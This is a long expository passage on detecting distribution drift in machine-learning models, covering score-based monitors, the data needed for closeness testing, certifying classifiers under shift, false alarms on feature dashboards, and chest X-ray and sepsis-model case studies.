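Most shifts are neither fully visible in a score nor fully hidden from it. Hallberg Szabadváry uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence per data point, to measure the two parts:

total divergence = divergence between the score distributions + average divergence among data points with equal scores

A monitor that uses only the scores can detect the first part of the divergence but not the second. Hallberg Szabadváry measures the divergence of the old data from the new. The same split holds for the divergence of the new data from the old, which determines the detection delay.

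Suppose a monitor records only whether each payment is odd or ordinary. The share of odd payments rises from 10% to 15%, while the share made by phone rises from 50% to 80% among both odd and ordinary payments. The first change contributes 0.012 nats of evidence per payment and the second 0.193, so the monitor misses 94% of the total. By Lorden's formula, with an average run length of one million, it needs about 1,130 payments to detect the shift. A monitor that also recorded how customers paid would need about 67.

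Hallberg Szabadváry also derives the hidden shift that is closest to any given new distribution. Its density at a data point z is

q(z) = t(z) × p_S(A(z)) / t_S(A(z))

Here t is the density of the new data, A(z) is the score of z, and p_S and t_S are the densities of the scores before and after the change. The formula reweights the new data so that their scores have the old distribution. The experiment with letters approximated this by choosing letters to match the digits' scores.

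No part of the change is hidden if the score is the likelihood ratio, the probability of a data point after the change divided by its probability before. Two kinds of payment then have the same score only if their probabilities have changed by the same factor. Their relative proportions are unchanged, so giving them the same score loses no evidence of the change.

However, the team must know the new distribution in advance to calculate this ratio. A ratio designed for one shift can also be useless for another. For the shift from (0, 0) to (20, 10), the ratio depends only on X, because the rule linking X to Y did not change. The ideal monitor for that shift would not use Y, so it would miss any change in the rule.

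A team can combine several scores instead. In the two-dimensional example, Hallberg Szabadváry suggests adding a score based on the distance from the old centre of the data, which reveals the shift. The team can also run a separate martingale for each score, with a stricter threshold. With ten martingales and a total false-alarm probability of 5%, each has to reach €200 instead of €20. If each point has a p-value of 0.1, this takes 16 points instead of nine. The extra delay is small, but the team can still miss a shift that affects none of the ten scores.

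### The price of covering every possible shift

A detector can avoid blind spots by comparing the full distributions, as the universal detectors discussed earlier do, but it may need an enormous amount of data. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, determined how much for data with k possible outcomes. To distinguish two identical distributions from two that differ by at least ε, a test needs on the order of

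max(k^(2/3) / ε^(4/3), k^(1/2) / ε²)

data points from each. Here ε is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes, which is twice the total variation distance.

Thirty yes-or-no features have 2^30 possible combinations, or about 1.07 billion. With ε = 0.1, the first term is 22.6 million and the second is 3.3 million, so the test needs over twenty million payments in each window, up to a constant factor. That is about three weeks of traffic at a million payments a day. With forty features, it would need 2.3 billion payments, or more than six years of traffic.

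Greater certainty requires much less additional data than extra features do. According to a formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020), reducing the chance of a wrong answer from one in ten to one in a million would less than double the data required in the thirty-feature example.

The large number is not due to a poor choice of test. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) describes a difficult pair of distributions that agree on all common outcomes and can differ only on rare ones. Suppose half of all payments are spread over about a million common combinations of features, which never change. The other half are spread over about 270 million rare combinations, and a new set may have replaced the old one. Few rare combinations occur more than once in a sample, so the main clue is whether any of them occur in both samples.

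With 100,000 payments in each sample, there would be about nine matches between rare combinations if nothing had changed, and none if a new set had replaced the old one. But the common combinations produce about 2,400 matches, and that number varies by about 50 by chance. A difference of nine is too small to detect against that variation, even though half of all payments may be of an entirely new kind. It becomes detectable only at around a million payments per sample, which is k^(2/3).

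Knowing the old distribution exactly would help, but detecting a change could still take too much data. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) note in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* that testing whether n yes-or-no features are completely random takes on the order of 2^(n/2) data points. For continuous measurements, no finite number of data points is enough to detect every possible change.

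### What makes real data easier

In the worst case, the probabilities of a billion combinations can vary freely. Real features usually depend on one another in simpler ways. If each of the thirty features depended directly on at most two others, as in a sparse Bayesian network, at most 120 probabilities would describe the whole distribution. Bun and colleagues list several kinds of structure that make testing efficient, including Bayesian networks and smooth or single-peaked distributions of one measurement. But a test that relies on such structure loses its guarantee if the drift breaks that structure.

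Bun and colleagues limit the changes that the test must find. They choose a family of yes-or-no questions about a data point and look for any question whose share of "yes" answers has changed by more than ε. In one of their examples, the aim is to find a simple rule that picks out a group overrepresented among patients with a disease. About d/ε² data points are enough if the family's VC dimension, the measure of flexibility introduced earlier, is d.

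A fraud team might ask only about combinations of two features, such as "foreign and by phone". Thirty features have 1,740 such combinations, and the set of them has a VC dimension of at most 10.

| What the test must detect | Payments needed with ε = 0.1, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Any change between two unknown distributions | 22.6 million |
| Any change from a known, completely random distribution | 3.3 million |
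| A change in the share of any two-feature combination | 1,000 |

The test in the last row still misses a change that affects only combinations of three features, but the team has chosen this limitation deliberately.

The same approach works for much richer families of questions. Bun and colleagues point out that a moderate number of data points is enough to test against every question that a reasonably small circuit can answer. But finding the question whose answer has changed may take an impractical amount of computing time.

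### Certifying a classifier on new inputs

A team may not need to detect every change if it can verify that its classifier still works. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study algorithms that receive labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs. The algorithm either accepts and outputs a classifier, or rejects. It must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

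- If it accepts, the classifier's error on the new inputs is at most ε.
- If the distribution of inputs has not changed, it accepts.

The algorithm may accept or reject a harmless change, so a rejection does not prove that the classifier has become worse. The advantage is that the first condition holds for any new distribution of inputs.

One of their methods looks for inputs whose classification is in doubt. Suppose the true rule is a straight line through the centre of a round cloud of training points, with fraud on one side and genuine payments on the other. The training data determine the line's direction to within one degree either way. Only points in two wedges, each two degrees wide, could be misclassified, and about 1.1% of the training points lie there. If 1% of the new inputs also lie in the wedges, a classifier that uses any line within that range is wrong on at most about 1% of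 the new inputs, wherever the other inputs lie. If 30% lie in the wedges, the algorithm rejects.

Another method compares averages of features and of their products, such as amount times distance from home. For many simple families of classifiers, if enough of these averages match, the training error carries over to the new inputs. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) tests only for shifts that could matter to the particular classifier. Some of its algorithms provably accept a wide range of harmless shifts. It also separates training from testing, so a company could train a model once and let its customers run a test that takes less computation on their own inputs. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to models that predict numbers, including some neural networks.

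These guarantees usually require the training inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution or random bits, and the true rule has to belong to a simple family. The rule also has to stay the same, or else the guarantee has to include the joint error, usually written λ, which is the smallest possible sum of a single classifier's errors on the old and new data. Suppose the correct answers flip for 10% of inputs while the mix of inputs stays the same. Any classifier is wrong about those inputs either before or after the change, so λ is at least 10%. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable, and Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that estimating λ generally requires labels from the new data.

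Instead of rejecting everything, a model can abstain on individual inputs. The fraud filter could keep judging familiar payments and send unfamiliar ones to an investigator. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives faster algorithms for this. The algorithms repeatedly find and remove a region that is much more common in the new data than in the training data, so few ordinary inputs are lost. The paper also cites a limit on the method. In some cases where the classifier that is best on the old and new data combined is wrong on 1% of the training data, either the error or the share of ordinary inputs rejected must be on the order of 10%.

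### When computing time is the obstacle

Certification can be much harder than ordinary learning. Suppose nearly all training payments are genuine, and fraud occurs only far from the centre in one unknown direction. The training data may contain no fraud, so a classifier that calls everything genuine looks excellent. To certify it, the algorithm must check that the new payments don't extend far out in any direction. With many features, there are too many directions to check one by one.

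Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) turned this into a lower bound in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*. A halfspace is a classifier that divides the inputs with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent. With d features, certifying one to error ε takes a number of steps that grows roughly as d raised to the power log(1/ε). The bound covers statistical-query algorithms, which use approximate averages instead of individual data points and include many standard methods, such as gradient descent.

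The gap is larger for some richer families, such as convex sets, which contain every point on the straight line between any two of their members. Ordinary learning takes roughly 2^√d steps, but Klivans and colleagues proved in 2023 that certification takes a number of steps exponential in d itself. Ignoring constants, 100 features would mean about a thousand steps for ordinary learning and 10^30 for certification.

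Stavropoulos proves a new lower bound for halfspaces when no classifier fits the data perfectly. Under a stricter version of the guarantee, the number of steps grows at least as fast as d raised to a power proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted excess error. Reducing ε from 10% to 1% therefore multiplies the exponent by ten.

Detecting that a rule has changed requires only a yes-or-no output, while learning the new rule requires producing a good classifier. A good enough learner can be used to build a detector by comparing the learner's output with the old classifier, but a detector's output doesn't identify the new rule. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this connection between learning and detection to show that a learning problem is hard.

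In Ma and colleagues' setting, labelled examples arrive one at a time, some labels are wrong, and the distribution can change by a total variation distance of at most Δ per step. The learner has to predict well under the current distribution. With unlimited computing time, the best achievable excess error is proportional to Δ^(1/2). Their efficient algorithm has an excess error proportional to Δ^(1/3). It uses windows of about Δ^(−2/3) examples, the same exponent as in the earlier calculation for slow drift. If Δ is one in a million, the two excess errors are 0.1% and 1%, ignoring factors that depend on the number of features and how clearly the classes are separated.

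To show that efficient algorithms can't do much better, Ma and colleagues construct a drift that is hard to detect. At first, the correct answer is always "yes", but a third of the labels are wrongly "no". Then the correct answer becomes "no" for a small but growing share of inputs, those on the far side of a boundary whose direction is unknown. The share of wrong labels falls just enough to keep the overall share of "no" labels at exactly a third. For example, when the correct answer is "no" for 5% of inputs, 31.5% of labels are wrong. The distribution of inputs also stays the same.

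A good enough learner would reveal this drift, because its classifier would start to output "no" for some inputs. But Ma and colleagues prove that no low-degree polynomial test can reliably detect it. Such a test adds up products of a few data values each and compares the total with a threshold. The proof doesn't cover every algorithm, but many researchers conjecture that when these tests fail on a natural problem of this kind, every fast algorithm fails too.

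A team that monitored the old classifier's error would see no change, because that classifier always answers "yes" and is wrong on a third of the labels both before and after the drift. The drift is not harmful in the sense used here, although it makes a better classifier possible. If a drift raises the deployed model's error and labels are available, checking for it with CUSUM takes little computing time, because the method needs only one addition per label.

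## Two hundred features tested every day: false alarms in production

Comparing whole distributions takes too much data when a model has many features, so monitoring teams often check one feature at a time. Many of the engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) had put an alert on every input and every prediction. Suppose the fraud filter reads 200 features, and every morning a dashboard compares the previous day's values of each one with the filter's training data. Each comparison is quick and easy to explain, but the dashboard makes 73,000 of them a year.

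### Measuring the gap

Two measures are especially common. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes, for every amount x, the share of payments of x or less in each window, and finds the largest difference between the two shares. If 40% of the training payments and 48% of yesterday's were for €30 or less, and no other amount gives a bigger difference, the gap is 0.08. When two windows of n independent payments come from the same distribution, the gap exceeds

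√(ln(2/α) / n)

with a probability of about α. A test at the 5% level sets α to 0.05 and raises an alarm above this value.

The population stability index (PSI), a favourite in credit scoring, divides a feature into bins, typically ten that each hold a tenth of the training data. If p is a bin's share of the old data and q is its share of the new data, the index is the sum over all bins of

(q − p) × ln(q/p)

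This equals the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions. For example, when the share of odd payments in the toy filter rises from 10% to 30%, the PSI is 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.27. Many teams treat a PSI above 0.2 as serious drift, whatever the feature or the model. In the toy filter, the drift becomes harmful once about 21% of payments are odd, but the PSI doesn't reach 0.2 until about 27% are.

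### Ten false alarms a day

The section on error rates showed that repeating one test over time makes a false alarm more likely. The dashboard also runs 200 tests at once. At the 5% level, they produce an average of ten false alarms a day when nothing has changed. If the features were independent, a day without a false alarm would occur about once in 78 years. Correlation between features doesn't change the average, but it concentrates the alarms on fewer days. If all 200 features were copies of one another, the team would get 200 false alarms on one day in 20 and none on the others.

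The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each feature is tested at 0.025%. The chance of any false alarm on a given day is then at most 5%, however the features are related, so false alarms occur on at most about 18 days a year on average.

The correction reduces the tests' power to detect real changes. A change in a feature's average that a test at the 5% level would detect on 80% of days is detected on only about 20% at the corrected level. If the change persists, the average wait for an alarm rises from just over one day to about five. To get back to 80%, the team would need about 2.6 times as many payments a day.

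Some of this loss of power is unnecessary when features are related. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, a guide to the company's monitoring software, warns that the correction can then make the false-alarm rate lower than intended by a factor of up to the number of features. With 200 identical features, the corrected dashboard would raise false alarms on one day in 4,000 instead of the intended one in 20, a far stricter guarantee than the team wanted.

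Seldon's software also offers a correction that controls the false discovery rate, the expected fraction of alarms that are false. In the standard version, the team sorts the 200 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/200. It then flags the features with the k smallest p-values. If a faulty data feed disturbs 20 features at once, the 20th p-value only has to be at most 0.005, a limit 20 times looser than Bonferroni's. On a day when nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so the method must keep the chance of any alarm to 5%, which it can do if the features are independent.

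Neither correction helps detect changes that don't appear in any single feature. For example, if foreign payments become larger and domestic ones become smaller, the overall distributions of amounts and countries may both stay the same.

### Trivial changes in large samples, missed changes in small ones

The threshold of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test shrinks as the windows grow. The table uses the example of the cardholder's age, which has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 15 years. Both windows are the same size.

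| Payments per window | Gap that raises an alarm at the 5% level | Rise in average age that produces this gap | Average PSI without drift (ten bins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.086 | 3.2 years | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 9 months | 0.0018 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 26 days | 0.00002 |

With a million payments in each window, the test can raise an alarm because the average cardholder is a month older than in the training data. A Bonferroni correction hardly helps, because it only raises the age difference needed for an alarm from 26 days to 41. The correction limits alarms caused by chance, and this one comes from a real but unimportant change.

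Repeat payments by the same cardholder, like clustered errors, make a large window less informative than it looks. If every cardholder made five payments and the two windows shared no cardholders, the test at a nominal 5% level would raise an alarm about 85% of the time when nothing had changed.

A filter that handles only 500 payments a day can miss harmful drift. After a Bonferroni correction, the gap has to exceed 0.134 to raise an alarm. For a yes-or-no feature, the gap is the change in the share of "yes", so the share of odd payments would have to rise from 10% to over 23%. By then, the toy filter's error would be past its tolerance.

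The PSI behaves differently because its threshold is a fixed amount of change, regardless of the number of payments. Chance alone almost never pushes the PSI over 0.2 in a large system but easily does in a small one. Without drift, the average PSI is roughly the number of bins minus one, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sizes of the two windows. For ten bins and a batch of 50 records, compared with a much larger reference, the average is about 0.18. A nearly empty bin can push the PSI higher still, because the logarithm of a tiny share is large in magnitude.

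Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no drift. With a threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised false alarms on all 30 days when each daily batch had 50 records, on 29 days with 100 records, on about 12 with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. It raised none with 300 or more. A small bank that copied a large bank's threshold could therefore get a false alarm every day.

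### Weekends and shopping days

So far, the only changes considered have been chance variation and slight ageing, but real payments also follow a weekly cycle. Suppose 10% of payments are foreign on weekdays and 17% at weekends. The training data cover whole weeks, so their average is 12%. The daily share differs from that average by 0.02 on weekdays and 0.05 at weekends. With a million payments a day, both gaps are more than ten times the threshold, so this feature triggers an alarm every day of the year although nothing is wrong.

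One option is to base the limits on past variation. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple rule that takes the average of a statistic over the past seven days and allows a chosen number of standard deviations either side. With three standard deviations, the permitted range for foreign payments runs from about 2% to 22%. Weekends no longer cause alarms, but a doubling of the share to 20% on a Tuesday doesn't cause one either.

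Comparing each Tuesday with earlier Tuesdays would reveal the jump, but it leaves the team only about 50 comparable days a year, and just one for an annual event such as Black Friday. Shankar and colleagues, who worked on monitoring at Meta, summarize each day's data separately and compare a new day with many individual past days, instead of with the day before or a single long-run average. This method still produced too many false alarms until they also dealt with related features.

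### Alarms that engineers stop reading

Meta's earlier system alerted an engineer whenever the share of non-missing values in any feature fell by more than 30%. Some of Meta's models have tens of thousands of features, many of them closely related, and at least one is nearly always broken, often without affecting the predictions. Shankar and colleagues report that engineers silenced the alerts. Some found that adjusting the thresholds by hand made the alerts more reliable, but this took too much work, and they eventually abandoned the system.

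The new method groups features that tend to move together and monitors the groups. In a case study on Instagram data, its precision was on average 2.1 times that of the baseline. Precision here is the fraction of alarms that came before a real drop in a retrained model's performance. Each group stays linked to its original features, so an engineer can trace an alarm to the feature that broke.

The interviews in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* suggest that Meta's experience was not unusual. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and could remember only one occasion in years that had justified getting up at night. Another described new colleagues who panicked on their first turn on call because they didn't yet know which alerts to ignore. Engineers who silence a noisy alert may also miss a real failure. No participant said that their company had solved the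 problem of setting alerts.

In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners and heard similar complaints about false alarms and thresholds. Only about a third of them answered the open question about difficulties, so the survey can't show how common alarm fatigue is. About 40% of participants said that finding and fixing a problem took three days to more than a week, which leaves a team little time for false leads.

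Teams tend to keep simple checks that point to an obvious fault. The interviewed engineers relied on checks for missing values, impossible values such as a negative age, and columns of the wrong type. Even these simple checks need upkeep. According to *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), engineers struggled to interpret limits that a former colleague had set by hand.

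Teams also monitor a model's predictions. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations. Participants discussed statistics on predictions, such as the share that were positive, in six sessions, and statistics on the model's inputs, such as the rate of missing values, in five. One team expected about 5% of its predictions to be positive, so it would have taken a jump to 20% as a sign that something was wrong with either the population or the model. An engineer in *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) described an alert for when software automatically approves fewer claims, which could mean more fraud.

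One of the focus-group teams reduced its false alarms by waiting for several signals to change together, such as a feature's missing-value rate and the distribution of predictions. If two unrelated signals each raise a false alarm on 5% of days, both do so on only 0.25% of days, or about once a year. Related signals will raise false alarms together more often. The rule also misses any failure that affects only one signal.

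Slow drift worried the interviewed engineers surprisingly little, because many retrained their models often, some daily. Delayed labels bothered them more. In *Time to Retrain?*, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the need for labels at the telecommunications company Ericsson. Their method groups recent data into clusters, asks experts to label a few examples from each, and trains a second model on the results. A standard detector tracks how often the second model disagrees with the deployed one. On one of Ericsson's own datasets, the method's precision was 57% better than that of an existing method that also used few labels, and it needed 99% fewer labels. Unlike a feature dashboard, it can in principle detect a change in the rule linking inputs to labels when the inputs stay the same, but only after the second model has learned from enough new labels.

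There is little other evidence from live systems. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of the 78 evaluated it in live production, and 45 contained no formal evaluation. The methods practitioners keep using therefore indicate what they find tolerable, and may not be the ones that detect the most harm.

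### What standards and laws ask for

There is no official threshold for drift. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists the detection of drift and falling performance as a barrier to monitoring. It also describes a lack of trusted guidelines, and uncertainty about how to set a baseline and how far a system may depart from it before someone acts. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. The report does not prescribe solutions. It focuses on generative AI, although Rao, Keller and colleagues consider the ideas relevant to other models too.

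The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Under Article 72, providers must follow a written plan and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, in proportion to its risk. The article does not specify a statistical test, size of drift or maximum delay. Providers must also report serious incidents, and organisations that use the systems must monitor them as the provider instructs. These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but excludes fraud detection from that category, so a bank could be legally required to monitor its credit-scoring model but not its fraud-detection model.

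The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines many AI medical devices before they go on sale. Afterwards, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out future changes to the model, such as retraining, and how the manufacturer will test them. With an authorised plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA encourages manufacturers to plan for monitoring performance in use, but leaves the methods and limits to them. In September 2025, it asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in practice, including how to detect drift.

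Neither set of rules sets a standard for detecting drift. A manufacturer could meet the rules with a monitoring plan based on either the PSI or the error rate, and the two measures could lead to opposite conclusions about the same change.

### Spending a limited number of alarms

The team therefore has to set its own limits, starting with how large a change must be before it matters. As with error rates, the dashboard can test whether the gap in a feature exceeds a tolerance of, say, 0.05. With a million payments in each window, a measured gap of 0.052 is enough to establish this at the 5% level. The ageing cardholders and weekday levels of foreign payments no longer cause alarms. With 500 payments in each window, the same guarantee could require a measured gap of up to about 0.136, so a small system would have to combine several days of data. The right tolerance differs between features,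 and the team can estimate it by altering a feature in old labelled data and measuring how much the model's error rises.

The second choice is how many false alarms the team can investigate. If it can handle two a month, or 24 a year, dividing these equally among 73,000 tests gives each test a level of about 0.033%. The team can also set higher levels for some tests than others, as long as the levels still add up to 24, because the expected number of false alarms is the sum of the levels even if the features are related.

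It makes sense to give more of the false-alarm budget to features that strongly influence the model. Suppose the team gives half the budget to the 20 most influential features and half to the other 180. Consider a change that a 5% test would detect on 80% of days. The daily chance of detecting it rises from 21% to 36% if it occurs in an influential feature, and falls from 21% to 17% if it occurs in one of the others. The total number of false alarms stays the same.

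To rank the features, the team can shuffle each one's values in labelled data and measure how much accuracy falls. Shankar and colleagues rejected weighting by importance at Meta, because clear importance scores aren't always available for deep models and frequent retraining changes the ranking. Recalculating the ranking is more realistic with 200 features and a model that changes every few months. Shuffling can understate the importance of closely related features, because the model may be able to rely on one when another is shuffled. Monitoring the distribution of predictions takes less work, and changes in features that the model ignores don't affect it. Like any single score, it can miss some problems, so the team still needs direct checks for faulty data.

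Every alarm needs an owner and a planned response. If a feature suddenly has many missing values, an engineer should check the data feed before anyone considers retraining. If the mix of payments has changed but the predictions look normal, a note in the log may be enough. If the predictions have also changed and the data feed is sound, the team can have a random sample of recent payments labelled to test directly whether the filter has become worse. Alarms that start on the same morning in related features should go to one person as a single incident. If nobody can say what they would do about an alarm, the team should remove it from the dashboard and give its share of the budget to another feature.

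## Chest X-ray and sepsis models in hospitals: drift without harm and alerts that alter outcomes

A hospital can often check its models' predictions against later diagnoses to see whether drift in the inputs does any harm. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) did this for a chest X-ray model in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. When COVID-19 arrived, the images changed visibly, but the model's measured accuracy stayed almost the same. Sepsis alerts are harder to check because doctors treat patients in response to them, which changes the outcomes.

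### Chest X-rays before and during the pandemic

The data were 239,235 X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a group of hospitals in Mississauga, Canada. A neural network estimated the probability of 14 findings, such as pneumonia, in each image. From March 2020, cloudy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, became much more frequent, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses. Both changes were obvious to radiologists.

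Kore and colleagues tried three detectors that need no labels. One used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to reduce each X-ray to 512 numbers. Another used only the classifier's 14 outputs, and the third combined the two. Each detector compared an older set of images with a newer one by checking whether images resembled others in their own set more than images in the other set. A shuffling test, like the one for independence described earlier, then checked whether the difference between the sets could be due to chance.

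To look for drift during the pandemic, the researchers compared sets of 500 images from periods about a month apart. The combined detector picked up both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's average AUROC, which measures how well it ranked images with a finding above those without, stayed roughly constant.

Kore and colleagues also created artificial drift by replacing part of the newer set with images of patients from one group, using 4,000 images per set. Replacing 5% with images of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for the combined detector to raise an alarm, but for patients over 65 it raised one only when 30% were replaced. They could not explain the difference.

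The detector was much weaker with smaller samples. With 500 images per set, it never detected an increase in male patients, even when images of men replaced half of the newer set. With 4,000, it detected the increase once images of men replaced 40% of the set. If half the patients were men initially, replacing 40% would raise their share to 70%. Counting the men in the patient records would reveal that change with only 500 patients, because the difference would be more than six standard errors. Image detectors are therefore most useful for changes that the hospital doesn't already record.

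### Why neither signal can replace the other

A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the arrival of a new disease in its X-rays, though retraining the model after every input alarm might not have improved it. The constant AUROC is also weaker evidence than it seems that the drift was harmless. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so failing to identify it could not lower the AUROC. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if every predicted probability became too high without changing order. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, which the pandemic may also have changed.

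Labels from human reviewers can mislead too. Suppose 90% of patients are men, so reviewers check 90 men and 10 women each month. The model is wrong about 5% of men and 20% of women, so its overall error rate is 6.5%. If the mix changes to 90% women, the true error rate rises to 18.5%, but reviewers who keep checking 90 men and 10 women will still find 6.5%. An input monitor would detect the new mix, and reviewers could then change their sample to match.

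Kore and colleagues recommend using drift alarms to decide when to measure performance again. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a later study of chest X-ray monitoring, also discusses what action is justified when signals disagree. Some drift in hospitals does cause harm. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model for intensive care trained on data from 2008 to 2010. Of 100 typical patients in 2017 to 2019, 11 would have sepsis. The model would miss one more of them than it would have originally, and would raise seven more false alarms among the other 89.

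### The sepsis alert that nurses complained about

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, to identify patients at risk. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the University of Michigan's hospital set it to alert staff at a score of 6.

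In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital turned off its sepsis alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The hospital's clinical AI committee decided to turn the alerts off, but nurses had noticed the problem first. They reported a rise in alerts that felt untenable, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Neither account mentions a statistical drift detector.

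*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and 23 other hospitals.

| Week, by days since the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
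| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

A week after the first case, the number of alerts had not risen, because the hospitals were emptying. But the share of patients with an alert was 10.6%, above the range of 8.5% to 9.6% in the previous nine weeks. A chart of this share would have shown the change a week earlier than a chart of the number of alerts. These figures combine 24 hospitals, and a single hospital's figures would vary more.

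The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have amounted to 14% of the 6,634 remaining patients, not 21%. The rest of the rise must have come from patients who were sicker than before or had a different illness.

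The nurses could not handle the workload, whether or not the alerts had become less accurate, and nobody has shown that they had. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they note that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. If COVID-19 made fever a poorer sign of bacterial sepsis, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest, there was real drift. But the published counts are also consistent with a model that was correctly identifying more patients in danger.

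### How good was the model?

The model already performed poorly at Michigan before the pandemic. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases in nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The stays were in 2018 and 2019, although the article links the result to the pandemic. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that only 12% of the model's alerts were correct in an independent test.

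Some of the model's apparent accuracy also came from doctors' decisions. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood test or antibiotics, the order goes into the patient's record, where the model can use it. When tested only on data from before such orders, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Across several outside evaluations, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

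Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Michigan had the lowest figure on both measures. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

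Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version for five and a half months at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing doctors the scores. They found no drift in its weekly accuracy. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Some of the new version's accuracy may therefore still depend on doctors' suspicions, although Wong, Currey and colleagues found only a small drop in a similar comparison.

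### How a useful alert comes to look wrong

If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient and the treatment works, the patient doesn't develop the condition, so the alert looks false in the hospital's records. Researchers call this effect of predictions on outcomes performativity. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a victim of its own success. A silent test avoids this problem because doctors don't see the alerts.

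Suppose a model predicts septic shock, a severe stage of sepsis, and flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients. Without early treatment, 300 of the flagged patients and 100 of the others would go into shock. Early treatment prevents 60% of cases.

| Flagged patients treated early | Shock among flagged patients | Shock among the others | Alerts that look correct | Share of shock cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
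| None | 300 | 100 | 30% | 75% |
| Half | 210 | 100 | 21% | 68% |
| All | 120 | 100 | 12% | 55% |

The model is the same in every row. As doctors act on more of its alerts, the number of patients who go into shock falls from 400 to 220, but the model appears to get steadily worse. A team that monitored the share of correct alerts might switch off a model that was preventing 180 cases of shock.

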